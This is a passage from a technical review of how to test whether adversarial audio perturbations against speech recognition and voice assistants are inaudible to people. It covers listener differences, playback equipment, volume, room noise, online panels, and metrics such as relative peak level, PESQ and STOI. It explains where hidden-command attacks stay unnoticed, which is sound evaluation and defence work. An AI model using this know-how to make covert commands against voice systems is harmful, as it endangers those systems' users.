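Some people are unusually good listeners for other reasons. *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function* separates two factors in hearing a tone in noise, which are how narrow a person's auditory filters are and how far the tone must stand out from the noise that passes through them. *Auditory Models for Gifted Listeners* (2000) studied people who were especially sensitive to the noise that audio encoders add. Their filters appeared to be of normal width, but some of them could detect unusually weak signals in noise. An ordinary hearing test would not identify these people because it uses tones in silence.

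Experts also differ in what they can hear. *Measuring the Characteristics of "Expert" Listeners* reports that members of expert panels vary in their sensitivity to different types of coding flaw. In the ABX test by Schwarzer and colleagues, the audio researchers' scores varied substantially. Their profession makes them a better panel than most, but the reviewers' results in the loudspeaker study suggest that working with audio does not replace training on the particular flaw.

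### One good listener among many

A recent test of headphone distortion shows how a few listeners can differ from the rest of a panel. In *The Surprising Truth About Headphone Distortion*, Lelièvre and Olive recorded music through several headphones at levels from 85 dBA to over 110 dBA, with distortion increasing as the level rose. They then removed differences in tone and loudness from the recordings and played them all at 83 dBA through one low-distortion pair of headphones.

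In the first experiment, 13 people compared these recordings with clean ones. The software made the distortion weaker after correct answers and stronger after wrong ones, until it settled where the listener was right about two-thirds of the time. On average, people needed recordings made at 104 to 112 dBA to hear the distortion, far louder than anyone should listen. But one person's average was 92.5 dBA, at least 10 dB below everyone else's. A distortion set 5 dB below the next-best listener's threshold would have seemed inaudible to the other 12, but this person would probably have heard it.

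The averages also leave out some of the best performances. The software could calculate a threshold only if a listener made mistakes, so the researchers discarded four runs in which listeners made none, even with the cleanest recordings. Lelièvre and Olive suspect that these listeners heard recording noise rather than distortion. If so, excluding the runs makes sense in a study of distortion. But in a test of imperceptibility, any difference that lets a listener tell the altered file from the original counts, so those four runs would be the most important results.

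The second experiment used recordings made at 94 dBA. Nine people rated how similar each one sounded to the clean original. The set included a hidden copy of the original, and only one person gave it a perfect score in all five trials. Seven people then took ten-trial ABX tests comparing two headphones. Nearly everyone failed, but one person, who was not the one with the perfect ratings, got nine out of ten.

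Lelièvre and Olive call this proof that people can tell the headphones apart, which is too strong. A guesser gets at least nine out of ten about 1% of the time, so among seven guessers there is roughly a 7% chance that at least one does. The perfect ratings are better evidence. Someone who gave the top score to one of the six versions at random would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of choosing the hidden original five times in a row. The listener who did so heard some difference, though it may have been noise in the recordings.

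Three people stood out, each for a different reason, and the most sensitive listener in the first experiment could not take part in the second. Nine of the 13 people in the first experiment had about 30 hours of training in hearing distortion, yet their thresholds were no better than those of the other four. With only four untrained people, this is weak evidence that training doesn't help, but it shows that a researcher can't identify the best listeners from training records alone.

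### Attention and expectation

In nearly all of these tests, people know that there may be something to hear, but the owner of a voice assistant usually doesn't. This difference affects how often owners will act on what they hear, even if they listen just as carefully, because a false alarm outside a test has consequences.

The standard model of signal detection shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a perturbation makes a recording sound noisier to a listener by one standard deviation of the normal variation between recordings. In a two-choice test, this listener would pick the altered file 76% of the time. If the same listener heard one file at a time and called 19% of clean files noisy, as listeners did in Qin and colleagues' first experiment, they would call 55% of altered files noisy. Someone at home who suspected every fifth recording would soon stop caring, but if they investigated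 only the oddest 1% of ordinary recordings, they would investigate 9% of altered ones.

The person's hearing is the same in all three cases, and repetition narrows the gap between the cases. If an attacker plays altered recordings on 20 independent occasions, the chance that this listener investigates at least once rises to about 85%.

This calculation also assumes full attention, and a busy listener will notice less. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers used a voice assistant without knowing when other sounds would play. They seldom noticed ultrasonic commands but often noticed audible ones that resembled noise, so being occupied did not stop them from hearing an obvious sound.

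Knowing what a recording contains makes its hidden speech easier to hear, just as a song lyric is easier to make out once you have read the words. Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) remark in *Disappeared Command* that people who already know the hidden content judge it differently from people who don't. Researchers who chose the hidden sentence are therefore poor judges of whether a stranger would understand it.

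How much researchers should tell listeners depends on the claim they are testing. To find out whether a bystander would understand a message or become suspicious, they should tell listeners as little as ethics allow, as *GhostPrefix* did. To find out whether anyone can hear a change at all, they should tell listeners everything, including the hidden words and when the perturbation is strongest. If listeners can't beat chance even with that help, that is much stronger evidence that the change is inaudible than if uninformed listeners miss it.

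### What a panel should report

A paper should give each participant's age rather than only the average. The average of about 42 in *Dompteur* could come from a group of people in their early forties or from a mixture of students and pensioners.

A study should also report its listeners' measured thresholds at every test frequency up to the highest in the recording. "Normal hearing" is too vague. The World Health Organization's definition, which Mo and colleagues use, requires an average threshold under 20 dB at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 Hz in the better ear. A man with the survey's median thresholds for his sixties meets it with an average of 18 dB, even though his threshold at 8 kHz is 57.5 dB. Liu and colleagues screened their volunteers' hearing and reported their age range and sex, explaining that sensitivity to high frequencies varies with all three. That is more than most studies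 of adversarial audio do, but readers still can't tell from a passed screening test what each person could hear.

Online studies cannot easily measure hearing thresholds in silence, because researchers don't know how loud the sound is at the listener's ear. They could instead ask people to detect tones in noise. The results depend less on volume and equipment, and the task is closer to hearing a perturbation behind speech.

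Researchers should state how many hours of training each listener had and which flaws they practised on, since a job title is weak evidence of either. They should also print the listeners' instructions word for word and state whether listeners knew that some files were altered.

A paper should list each person's score next to their age, hearing thresholds and training, and say which runs the researchers excluded and why. If the highest scorers also have the best hearing at 8 kHz, they are probably hearing the perturbation at high frequencies.

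## How equipment, volume and background noise change the result

People may be able to make out a hidden message through one device but not through another. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, 38 people with normal hearing listened to every file on laptop speakers and then on noise-cancelling headphones. Their recognition rates, given earlier, were about 4% on the laptop and 23% on the headphones. For the study's own attack, they reported background speech in 15% of cases on the laptop and 46% on the headphones.

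The listeners also judged unaltered songs and files from two older attacks. The table gives the rounded results, with recognition after two hearings.

| Files | Reported speech: laptop | Reported speech: headphones | Recognised command: laptop | Recognised command: headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered songs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The study's own attack | 15% | 46% | 4% | 23% |
| First older attack | 79% | 95% | 36% | 55% |
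| Second older attack | 94% | 98% | 64% | 70% |

Listeners called the unaltered songs normal about 92% of the time on both the laptop and the headphones, so headphones did not make them more suspicious of everything. They labelled 87% of the study's own altered files as noisy or as containing speech on the laptop, which they used first, and 94% on the headphones. Headphones had a larger effect on what people took the sound to be. The share of files they called "noisy audio" fell from 72% to 48%, while the share in which they heard a voice tripled. If listeners had been asked only whether the files sounded normal, the measured effect of equipment would have been much smaller.

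The order of the test complicates the comparison between the laptop and the headphones. Everyone used the laptop first, so they had already heard every file at least once, and had tried to write down the words in some of them, before they put on the headphones. If all three attacks carried the same ten commands, listeners could also have learned the phrases from the easy files and recognised them in the hard ones.

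For the second older attack, practice could explain the whole gain. Recognition rose by 7 percentage points between the first and second hearings on the laptop, and by only 4 more at the first hearing on headphones. For the study's own attack, the second hearing on the laptop added half a point and switching to headphones added nearly 12. This suggests that equipment mattered, although listeners may also have been helped by having learned the phrases. Researchers could have separated the effects of practice and equipment by starting half the listeners on headphones.

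Even with a balanced order, the test would have compared two complete set-ups. The headphones reproduced a different range of frequencies, blocked out sound from the room and may have played at a different volume. The paper does not report the volume for either device.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, also used both kinds of equipment but did not report separate results for each. Twenty volunteers with a background in music judged 300 altered clips of synthetic singing, half through loudspeakers and half through high-fidelity headphones. They rated 85.25% of the clips free of artefacts when they heard them alone, and found 74.75% indistinguishable from the original in labelled pairs.

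If each device contributed half of the judgements, the 74.75% average could come from about 75% on both, or from 90% on loudspeakers and 59.5% on headphones. The published average cannot rule out the second case, which would be a serious warning about headphone listeners. Liao and colleagues also do not describe using pairs of identical clips, so listeners may have imagined some of the differences they reported.

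### What happens between the file and the ear

A device's frequency response is how strongly it reproduces each frequency. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly because they cannot move enough air, and this can remove the sound that was hiding a perturbation.

Suppose a deep voice has a strong component at 70 dB, which hides sounds at a somewhat higher frequency up to 50 dB. A perturbation at that higher frequency with a level of 44 dB is 6 dB below the masking threshold. A small speaker weakens the voice component by 15 dB but reproduces the perturbation in full. If the threshold also falls by 15 dB, to 35 dB, the perturbation is 9 dB above it.

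The real change could be larger. In the hearing model that Qin and colleagues used, the limit at frequencies above a loud masker falls faster than the masker's level. One Bark above the masker, a 15 dB drop in its level lowers the limit by about 21 dB, which would leave the perturbation almost 15 dB over the limit. But a voice also has higher-frequency components that the small speaker reproduces well, and these may still hide the perturbation.

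The same speaker can also hide a low-frequency perturbation by weakening it, so that only people with better equipment hear it. Because a laptop can unmask some perturbations and fail to play others, a test on headphones alone or a laptop alone could miss audible changes.

For tests of small impairments, the ITU prefers loudspeakers whose response stays within a 4 dB band from 40 Hz to 16 kHz, measured directly in front of the loudspeaker and without room effects. Such a loudspeaker shifts the balance between a masker and a perturbation by at most about 4 dB, so the perturbation in the example would stay below the threshold. A perturbation with a 6 dB margin may therefore pass a properly run laboratory test and still be audible on a cheap speaker.

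Loudspeakers also distort, adding frequencies that are not in the recording. For a loudspeaker playing at 90 dB, the ITU allows each added harmonic to reach 1% of the amplitude of the original tone, or 3% for tones up to 250 Hz. One per cent is 40 dB weaker, so a 90 dB tone at 1 kHz may come with a 50 dB tone at 2 kHz, loud enough to hide a faint perturbation near 2 kHz. Distortion can also make inaudible sounds audible. For example, two components at 20 and 21 kHz can produce a third at 1 kHz, the difference between them. Lelièvre and Olive's results suggest that distortion is probably a minor problem in headphones at ordinary volumes.

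When audio is played over loudspeakers, the room adds reflections that fill the pauses where a perturbation is otherwise easiest to hear. Headphones avoid these reflections. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops. The ITU's formula gives an average reverberation time of 0.25 seconds for a listening room of 100 cubic metres. In that room, speech falls by 40 dB in about 0.17 seconds. In a living room with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, the same fall takes 0.4 seconds. If a perturbation is 40 dB weaker than the speech, the reverberation of the last word could drop below it during a 0.3-second pause in the listening room but not in the living room.

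Reflections also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on where the listener sits. The ITU recommends that early reflections between 1 and 8 kHz be at least 10 dB weaker than the direct sound. A single reflection at that limit can raise the level at a given frequency by up to 2.4 dB or lower it by up to 3.3 dB. If a bare wall or desk returns a reflection only 3 dB weaker than the direct sound, the range widens to about +4.6 to −10.7 dB. The balance between a masker and a perturbation could then change by up to 15 dB. At 4 kHz, where a wavelength is less than 9 cm, a small head movement may be enough to cause this change.

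Headphones that block outside noise also reduce masking. Seol, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of the Noise-Canceling Technology on How We Hear Sounds*, surrounded listeners with recorded bus and café noise at 80 dBA and measured the sound near the eardrum through a thin tube. For 15 people with normal hearing, switching on the noise cancelling lowered the level by 12 to 14 dB at 250 and 500 Hz, but by only 4 to 5 dB over the range from 200 to 6,000 Hz. Noise cancelling should therefore do more to make a low hum audible than a hiss. In 15 people with hearing loss, one of the two earphones reduced the low frequencies by less than 9 dB, so the same product does not reduce noise equally for everyone.

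Streaming services, phone calls and Bluetooth headphones usually compress sound in a way that discards detail, which can change the test without anyone noticing. Encoders based on hearing models discard or blur the parts of a sound they calculate to be inaudible, and these are likely to include a perturbation designed around a similar calculation. Listeners may then fail to tell two recordings apart because the encoder has removed much of the difference or covered it with added noise. The zero-query study gives a wireless model as its example of headphones and does not mention whether listeners connected it by cable. Researchers can prevent this problem by playing uncompressed files over a wired connection, and can then repeat the test in whatever format an ordinary listener would use.

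### How loud people listen

Turning up the volume can make a faint sound in a pause audible, as the earlier example showed, so a test result depends on how loudly people play recordings, which varies a great deal. *Repeat measures of hearing ability and ear health* describes an experiment in which more than 4,400 eleven-year-olds set a CD player to their usual volume for music. Researchers had measured each setting on a manikin with artificial ears. The top setting, 25, gave 85 to 86 dBA, and each step changed the level by about 1 dB.

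The average setting was 9.2 (roughly 69 dBA), with a standard deviation of 5.9 steps, and the children's choices ranged from the lowest setting to the highest. A child at the highest setting heard everything 14 to 19 dB louder than the average child. A component 10 dB below the threshold in quiet at the average setting would therefore be 4 to 9 dB above it for that child.

Adults also differ in the volume they choose. Seol and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 38 people with normal hearing chose average levels of 75 to 78 dBA in quiet, depending on earphone style. In another, 25 adults using earphones that sealed the ear canal chose an average of only 60 dB in quiet, with a standard deviation of 13 dB. If those levels followed a bell curve, about a third of them were more than 13 dB from the average.

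Equipment affects the volume people choose. Amarante and Zalewski (2025), in *Personal Listening Device, Personal Headphones, and Song Choice's Influence*, measured sound levels in the ear canals of 21 students who listened on their own devices and on the researchers' computer. Levels were significantly higher on the students' own devices than on the computer, and higher with in-ear models than with over-the-ear headphones. A laboratory that lets people choose a comfortable volume on its own computer may therefore test them at a lower level than they use every day.

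Noise makes people turn the sound up. In street noise, the 38 listeners raised their average level to 83–89 dBA, 8 to 11 dB above their choice in quiet. The street noise may cover whatever the extra volume would reveal. But a person who then walks into a quiet room without turning the volume down hears the recording about 10 dB louder than they would choose there, with no street noise to hide the faint parts. A test in which people set the volume separately for each room would not include this case.

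Listeners tend to choose a lower volume when noise cancelling is on. Seol and colleagues found this in seven of eight comparisons, and for the eighth the paper's text and table disagree about the direction of the difference. Good isolation can therefore make a perturbation easier to hear by removing the noise, but also harder to hear because the listener turns the volume down. Which effect is larger will depend on the noise, the earphones and the person.

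Researchers can measure the playback level by playing a steady noise of known digital level. For headphones, they measure it with an artificial ear. For a loudspeaker, they use a sound level meter placed where the listener's head will be. They then fix the volume control and publish its setting and the measured level. For its 78 dBA loudspeaker calibration, the ITU uses pink noise, which has equal power in every octave. To set the headphone level, the listener sits at the same spot and adjusts the headphones until they sound as loud as the loudspeakers.

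The Cadenza Project's *Listening tests*, the plan for an evaluation of music processing, reports that a 1 kHz tone at the digital maximum produced 99 dB SPL in an artificial ear, with a particular headset and the computer's volume at 100%. From this measurement, one can calculate that a component of a perturbation 80 dB below the maximum at that frequency would reach about 19 dB, well above the average threshold in quiet of 3.4 dB. If the listener turned the volume down by 20 dB, the component would fall to about −1 dB and most people would not hear it. Supplying everyone with the same headset standardizes the frequency response but not the volume. The project lets participants choose their own volume for safety and comfort, and accepts that nobody will know the level they hear.

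Testing at two fixed levels would be more informative than testing at one. The lower level could be near the average that people prefer, and the higher one perhaps 15 dB above it. If the lower level were 76 dBA, the higher would be 91 dBA. Seol and colleagues cite a rule that allows eight hours a day at 85 dBA and halves the time for every additional 3 dB. By that rule, a person can safely listen at 91 dBA for about two hours a day, far longer than a session of short clips needs to last.

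Online, researchers usually have to rely on instructions to control the volume. *Human perception of avian biodiversity in naturalistic auditory scenes* played sounds at 60 dB SPL in the laboratory, but had online participants adjust the volume until a noise at the same digital level as the test sounds was comfortable. This keeps the noise comparable with the test sounds but leaves the actual listening level unknown. The starting position of the volume control may also influence the level people choose. In *Reliability of web-based affective auditory stimulus presentation*, online participants began with a volume slider at 80 and settled on an average of 76, although individual choices ranged from 27 to 100. For detection tests, it would make more sense to ask for the highest comfortable volume than for a comfortable one.

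### How quiet a quiet room has to be

The ITU recommends that steady background noise in the listening room stay at or below the standard NR 10 curve, and never exceed NR 15. NR 10 allows 10 dB in the octave around 1 kHz. Less than a quarter of that noise falls in the critical band around 1 kHz, so the level in that band is about 3.5 dB. Narrow-band noise can hide a tone about 4 dB weaker than itself, according to the experiments that Painter and Spanias describe, so this noise could hide a tone of about −0.5 dB. A tone that weak is already below the average threshold in quiet, so noise at NR 10 has almost no effect on what an average listener detects at this frequency.

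Most homes are much noisier. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* presents a free online tool for measuring hearing thresholds. The tool cannot measure the noise in a participant's room, so the paper suggests using a smartphone app and calls a level below 45 dBA "definitely sufficient" for auditory testing. That limit is too lenient for a barely audible perturbation, though it may be adequate for tests with louder sounds. If noise at 45 dBA has equal power in every octave, its level in the critical band around 1 kHz is about 31 dB, which could hide a tone of up to 27 dB. A perturbation during a pause in the audio could then be nearly 24 dB above the threshold in quiet without anyone hearing it through open headphones or a loudspeaker.

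Researchers can also add noise on purpose. In the ABX test of near-ultrasonic sounds mentioned earlier, the loudspeaker played recordings of five settings, from a quiet place to a busy street. The 32 listeners' average accuracy was between 47.5% and 52.5% in every setting. Because accuracy was this low even in the quiet setting, the test cannot show how much the noise in the other four would hide.

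To find out how much noise hides a perturbation, researchers need to start with one that people can hear in quiet and raise the noise until detection falls to chance. In a real café, noise comes from all around, and people can separate sounds more easily when they come from different directions. Seol and colleagues played café noise from four loudspeakers around each listener, which is closer to a real café than mixing the noise into the test file. Real noise also rises and falls, so during a brief lull a listener may hear a perturbation that steady noise of the same average level would have covered.

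### What a laboratory can control

The ITU wrote its standard for impairments "so small as to be undetectable without rigorous control" of the experiment, and most adversarial perturbations that papers call imperceptible fit that description. The standard limits noise, reflections and distortion. Researchers are also asked to report the measured response of every loudspeaker in the room and any departure from the requirements, which lets another laboratory repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. For headphone tests, the room has to meet only the limit on background noise, so a team without a specialised listening room could still follow much of the standard.

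The standard allows researchers to reject data from listeners who turn out to be guessing, so that they get precise grades of a flaw. This makes sense when measuring how annoying a flaw is to the people who can hear it, but the rule needs changing for adversarial audio, where the question is whether anyone can hear the change at all. Dropping the guessers would exaggerate how often people detect it. Researchers should keep everyone's results and check sensitivity using the trials with known faint flaws described earlier.

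The result still applies only to one room, one playback level and one or two devices. This does not matter much if the laboratory's conditions make the perturbation easiest to hear, but the small-speaker example shows that excellent equipment can leave a perturbation inaudible. A laboratory that wants to find the worst case should therefore include some bad loudspeakers and measure their frequency response.

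A study can test whether a change is audible on different devices, without letting listeners know which device they are hearing, by adapting Lelièvre and Olive's method. Researchers would record the original and altered files through a laptop, a smart speaker and cheap earphones, then play the pairs in random order through one good pair of headphones. Listeners could not favour a device because of its appearance, and the order of the devices would vary. These recordings, unlike Lelièvre and Olive's, would have to keep each device's frequency response.

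### What online panels can control

Online tests reach more people and more equipment. In *Influence of recreational noise on temporal fine structure processing in college going students*, about 90% of the students who used personal listening devices used earphones, 40% loudspeakers and 35% headphones, so equipment varies even within one group of students. The ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (P.808, 2021) sets out how to collect quality ratings from people at home. The ITU describes the method as complementary to laboratory tests.

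*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes a program that runs the standard's checks on Mechanical Turk. Participants take a hearing test and a test of whether they are using both earpieces. To check their surroundings, they choose the better sound in each of four pairs. A pass is valid for 30 minutes. The program also includes questions with known answers to catch people who are not listening.

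The checks appear to help. Naderi and Cutler repeated a rating study on five separate days. Among people who passed the test of their surroundings, ratings from different days had an average correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.855 among people who failed. Headset detection was less useful. The program found a headset in only 40.1% of sessions, but it cannot detect many headphones that lack a microphone, so people in the other sessions were not necessarily using loudspeakers.

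Behavioural tests can identify headphone users without anyone inspecting their equipment. *Headphone Screening to Facilitate Web-Based Auditory Experiments* (Woods, 2017) introduced a test in which participants hear three low-pitched tones and choose the quietest. One of the other two tones has opposite polarity in the left and right channels, so when it is played over two loudspeakers, the sound waves partly cancel in the air and the tone seems faint. The waves do not cancel this way over headphones, so headphone users should choose correctly.

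*An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) reports that everyone wearing headphones passed its test in the laboratory, compared with 18% of people using loudspeakers. Online, only 65% of participants passed, although all were told to wear headphones. If the laboratory rates also applied online, about 43% of the online participants were using loudspeakers, which is more than the 35% who failed because some loudspeaker users pass. This estimate is probably too high, because when 100 trusted volunteers took the test on their own equipment, only 70% passed with headphones on.

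Milne and colleagues therefore developed another test of whether volunteers are wearing headphones. It plays the same noise to both ears but inverts the sound waves in a narrow band around 600 Hz in one ear. The brain combines the two signals into a faint tone, which largely disappears when loudspeakers mix the channels in the air. The test accepts 80% of headphone users and 20% of loudspeaker users. If 60% of volunteers wear headphones, about one in seven of those who pass will still be using loudspeakers. Requiring volunteers to pass a second test as well lowers the share of loudspeaker users accepted to about 7%, but turns away more headphone users.

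*Web-based psychoacoustics* gives good reasons to prefer headphones, which reduce outside noise and avoid the effects of loudspeaker placement and reverberation. But a person with cheap earphones at low volume can pass either test. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test* (Wycisk, Kopiez and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this with a procedure that standardises the volume adjustment, checks for stereo playback and estimates the lowest frequency that a device reproduces. Its sequel, *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, adds a way to distinguish headphones from loudspeakers. For adversarial audio, the lowest frequency may be the most useful of these measurements, because it could identify participants whose equipment cannot reproduce a low-pitched masker.

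Whether to exclude loudspeaker users depends on the claim being tested. Headphones in a quiet room are a sensible place to start when testing whether anyone can hear a change. But a test of whether smart speaker owners would notice it should include people listening through loudspeakers, since they are the most relevant participants.

### Why matching quality ratings do not settle detection

Online ratings can agree well with laboratory ratings. Naderi and Cutler collected online ratings for 200 speech files from an earlier laboratory study, covering 50 kinds of degradation. With 96 ratings for each kind in both studies, the average scores correlated at 0.954 and typically differed by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that online panels can rank telephone systems by quality.

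A high correlation between online and laboratory scores is weak evidence about barely audible changes. It is easier to get when the files range from good to obviously bad, because both panels will put the worst ones at the bottom. It would also stay high if every online listener were somewhat less sensitive to small flaws. If one listener in ten heard a perturbation and scored the file a whole point lower because of it, the average would fall by only 0.1, less than half the typical difference between the online and laboratory results.

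The files in that comparison were also narrowband speech, as in ordinary telephone calls, with little bass and no high frequencies. Differences between a laptop and good headphones matter much less for such files than for music or full-range speech. Naderi and Cutler cite earlier findings that people are worse at telling sounds apart through loudspeakers than through headphones.

Researchers could measure the sensitivity lost by testing online directly, by giving an online panel and a laboratory panel the same detection test with perturbations at several strengths. If the online panel needed a perturbation 10 dB stronger to reach the same detection rate, the online test would be 10 dB less sensitive.

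Differences in listening conditions can greatly increase the number of trials a study needs. Suppose that people detect a change 70% of the time with good headphones in a quiet room and guess in all other conditions, and that one online participant in five has such a set-up. The online average is then 54%. By the formula given earlier, an online study needs about 1,220 trials to detect that reliably, compared with about 47 in a laboratory that uses good headphones in a quiet room. A laboratory that tests only in other conditions cannot detect the effect with any number of trials, because its listeners are all guessing.

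The two methods work best in sequence. Researchers can first use an online panel, which covers many devices and rooms, to find people who score unusually well, then ask them to repeat the test with new trials on the same equipment. If these listeners score well again, the researchers can borrow the device, measure its frequency response and playback level, and find out in the laboratory whether the listener or the equipment accounts for the high scores.

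## Measuring similarity by calculation instead of by listening

A careful listening test can take thousands of trials, but a computer can compare two recordings in a fraction of a second. Papers on adversarial audio therefore often report a similarity measure, a number calculated from the original and altered recordings that is meant to indicate how alike they sound. Some measures use only the amplitudes of the samples. Others use a model of human hearing or are fitted to listeners' judgements.

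### Measures taken from the waveform

The simplest measure is the largest change to any sample, max |δᵢ|. Vadillo and Santana cite an attack that altered only the lowest 8 bits of 16-bit samples. This limits each change to 255 on a scale that runs to about 32,768, or 42 dB below the digital maximum. If the recording peaks at 40 dB below the maximum, the perturbation can be almost as large as the recording.

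Many papers on speech recognition therefore state the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak:

relative peak level = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

At −32 dB, the perturbation's largest sample is about a fortieth of the recording's largest sample.

The SNR, defined in the first section, compares average power instead of peaks, so a change that is smaller by one measure can be larger by the other. The table compares two changes to a one-second recording of 16,000 samples, with a largest sample of 0.5 and an average power of 0.01. One is a steady hiss that moves every sample up or down by 0.005, and the other is a click that changes one sample by 0.25.

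| Perturbation | Largest change | Relative peak level | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hiss | 0.005 | −40 dB | 26 dB |
| Single click | 0.25 | −6 dB | 34 dB |

The hiss is 34 dB weaker by relative peak level, but the click is 8 dB weaker by SNR. A listener might hear both.

None of these three measures depends on when the perturbation occurs in the recording. A short burst of hiss gets the same values whether it occurs during a loud vowel, which may mask it, or in the silence afterwards, when nothing masks it. The measures don't depend on frequency either, so a hum at 50 Hz gets the same values as an equally strong tone at 4 kHz, where hearing is far more sensitive.

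### Testing the customary −32 dB limit on listeners

According to Vadillo and Santana, earlier papers on speech recognition considered a relative peak level below −32 dB acceptable. One justification for a limit of about this size is that speech is roughly 30 dB louder than the background noise in a quiet room. This is a poor argument for inaudibility, because people can often hear the background noise when the speech stops.

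Vadillo and Santana tested the limit on one-second spoken commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop". Each perturbation had to work on every recording of one command, so quiet and loud recordings received the same added signal. They chose these shared perturbations because they need more distortion than perturbations tailored to single recordings, which they had judged "undoubtedly imperceptible" in early trials.

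The perturbations seemed inaudible by the customary measure, relative peak level. In every class of recording except the one without speech, the average level was below −40 dB and between 89% and 99% of the recordings met the −32 dB limit.

Eighteen people then took a listening test. Vadillo and Santana sorted the recordings by average level into quiet, medium and loud groups, with the medium group spanning 20 dB. Six people heard each group, and each person did six ABX trials.

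| Recordings | Correct answers | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

Listeners were highly confident in more than 75% of their answers for the quiet and medium recordings, and had low confidence in 75% of their answers for the loud ones. Different people heard each group of recordings, but differences between listeners are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the quiet and loud groups.

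The same people also heard clips one at a time and rated how natural each one sounded from 1 to 5. Among quiet recordings, 86.9% of the altered clips received a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the unaltered ones. Among loud recordings, the altered clips received a 4 or 5 more often than the unaltered ones. Listeners identified the command correctly in about 94% of all clips, and nine of their 13 mistakes were on unaltered clips. As in other studies, listeners could understand the words even when the change was obvious.

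The customary measure puts quiet and loud recordings in the right order. The same added signal has a relative peak level about 20 dB lower in a recording that is 20 dB louder. The listening results are evidence against the −32 dB limit, but not against measuring relative level.

This evidence is incomplete because Vadillo and Santana report how many recordings in the whole collection met the limit, but not how many in the listening test did. Quiet recordings were the most likely to exceed it, so some of the changes that people heard so easily may have been above −32 dB. Their website of sound examples gives more direct evidence. It includes clips with relative peak levels of −32, −35 and −40 dB, and they describe the perturbations as easily detectable. This is their own judgement, but readers can check it by listening to the clips with headphones.

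These percentages come from the preprint. In the journal version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) used 36 participants and also concluded that the usual measures do not reliably reflect how similar the recordings sound to people.

### Measuring speech and background separately

Vadillo and Santana propose splitting each recording into two parts. The speech part is the continuous stretch that contains about 95% of the recording's energy, and everything outside it is background. They then compare the perturbation with the recording in each part, using both peak levels and mean levels. The mean level of a stretch of d samples is

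20 log₁₀((|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|) / d)

Suppose the samples have an average size of 0.1 in the spoken half of a recording and 0.002 in the background half, and the perturbation averages 0.0005 throughout. The perturbation is 46 dB weaker than the speech but only 12 dB weaker than the background. Measured over the whole recording, it is 40 dB weaker than the original audio, which hides the small difference in the background half.

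The perturbations in the study showed the same pattern. In the speech part, nearly all were well below −32 dB. In the background part, most exceeded −32 dB by the mean measure, and about half were above −20 dB.

No fixed correction would convert the customary measure into the background measure, because the difference between them ranges from 16 to 27 dB across the ten sound examples with both figures. One clip, for example, is at −32 dB by the customary measure and −7 dB by the background measure. The two measures can also rank clips differently. A clip at −35 dB by the customary measure is milder than one at −30 dB, but it is worse by the background measure, at −8 dB compared with −13 dB.

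The proposal fits what is known about masking, since a quiet background hides less than speech does. There is less evidence that it predicts whether listeners will notice a change. Vadillo and Santana state that the background measure agrees better with human judgement, but their preprint does not report a correlation between the two. The split also suits only single words, because in a sentence the stretch with 95% of the energy would include the pauses between words. Researchers would have to measure each pause separately. Vadillo says in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021) that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

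### Measures built on hearing or on human ratings

More elaborate measures try to predict what a person would report. They differ in what they compare and in the data behind them.

| Measure | What it compares | What its developers fitted it to |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Both recordings after a simplified model of hearing | Ratings of speech quality from 1 to 5 |
| STOI | How energy rises and falls in each frequency band | How well people understand speech |
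| PEMO-Q | Both recordings after a model of the ear | Audio quality |
| Fréchet Audio Distance | Averages and spreads of features from a neural network | No listeners; the network learned from sounds or music |
| CDPAM | Features from a network trained for this purpose | "Same or different" answers, then choices of the closer of two sounds |
| Speech-regression score | A set of audio features | Similarity ratings from 30 students |
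| PAMT | Features from a music network, adjusted by a second network | Altered and original versions of music clips |

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) became an ITU standard for telecommunications in 2001. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program aligns the two recordings in time and level, converts both with a model of hearing, adds up the differences, and uses the total to predict the average rating listeners would give. The ITU has since withdrawn PESQ in favour of its successor, POLQA, but researchers still use PESQ widely.

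STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) instead predicts whether people will understand the words. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, note that scores from its successor, ESTOI, should rise with intelligibility, but not in proportion to it, and that the relationship depends on the recordings. A score of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that listeners will understand 97% of the words. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* uses POLQA, ESTOI and the SNR to report how audible its perturbations are, although POLQA predicts quality and ESTOI predicts intelligibility.

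Fréchet Audio Distance compares two collections of features, each summarised as a bell curve. For a single feature with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The real calculation uses many features. It keeps only their averages and spreads, so it discards the order of events. If a network calculates features for each second of a clip, shuffling the order of those features leaves the distance from the original clip at zero.

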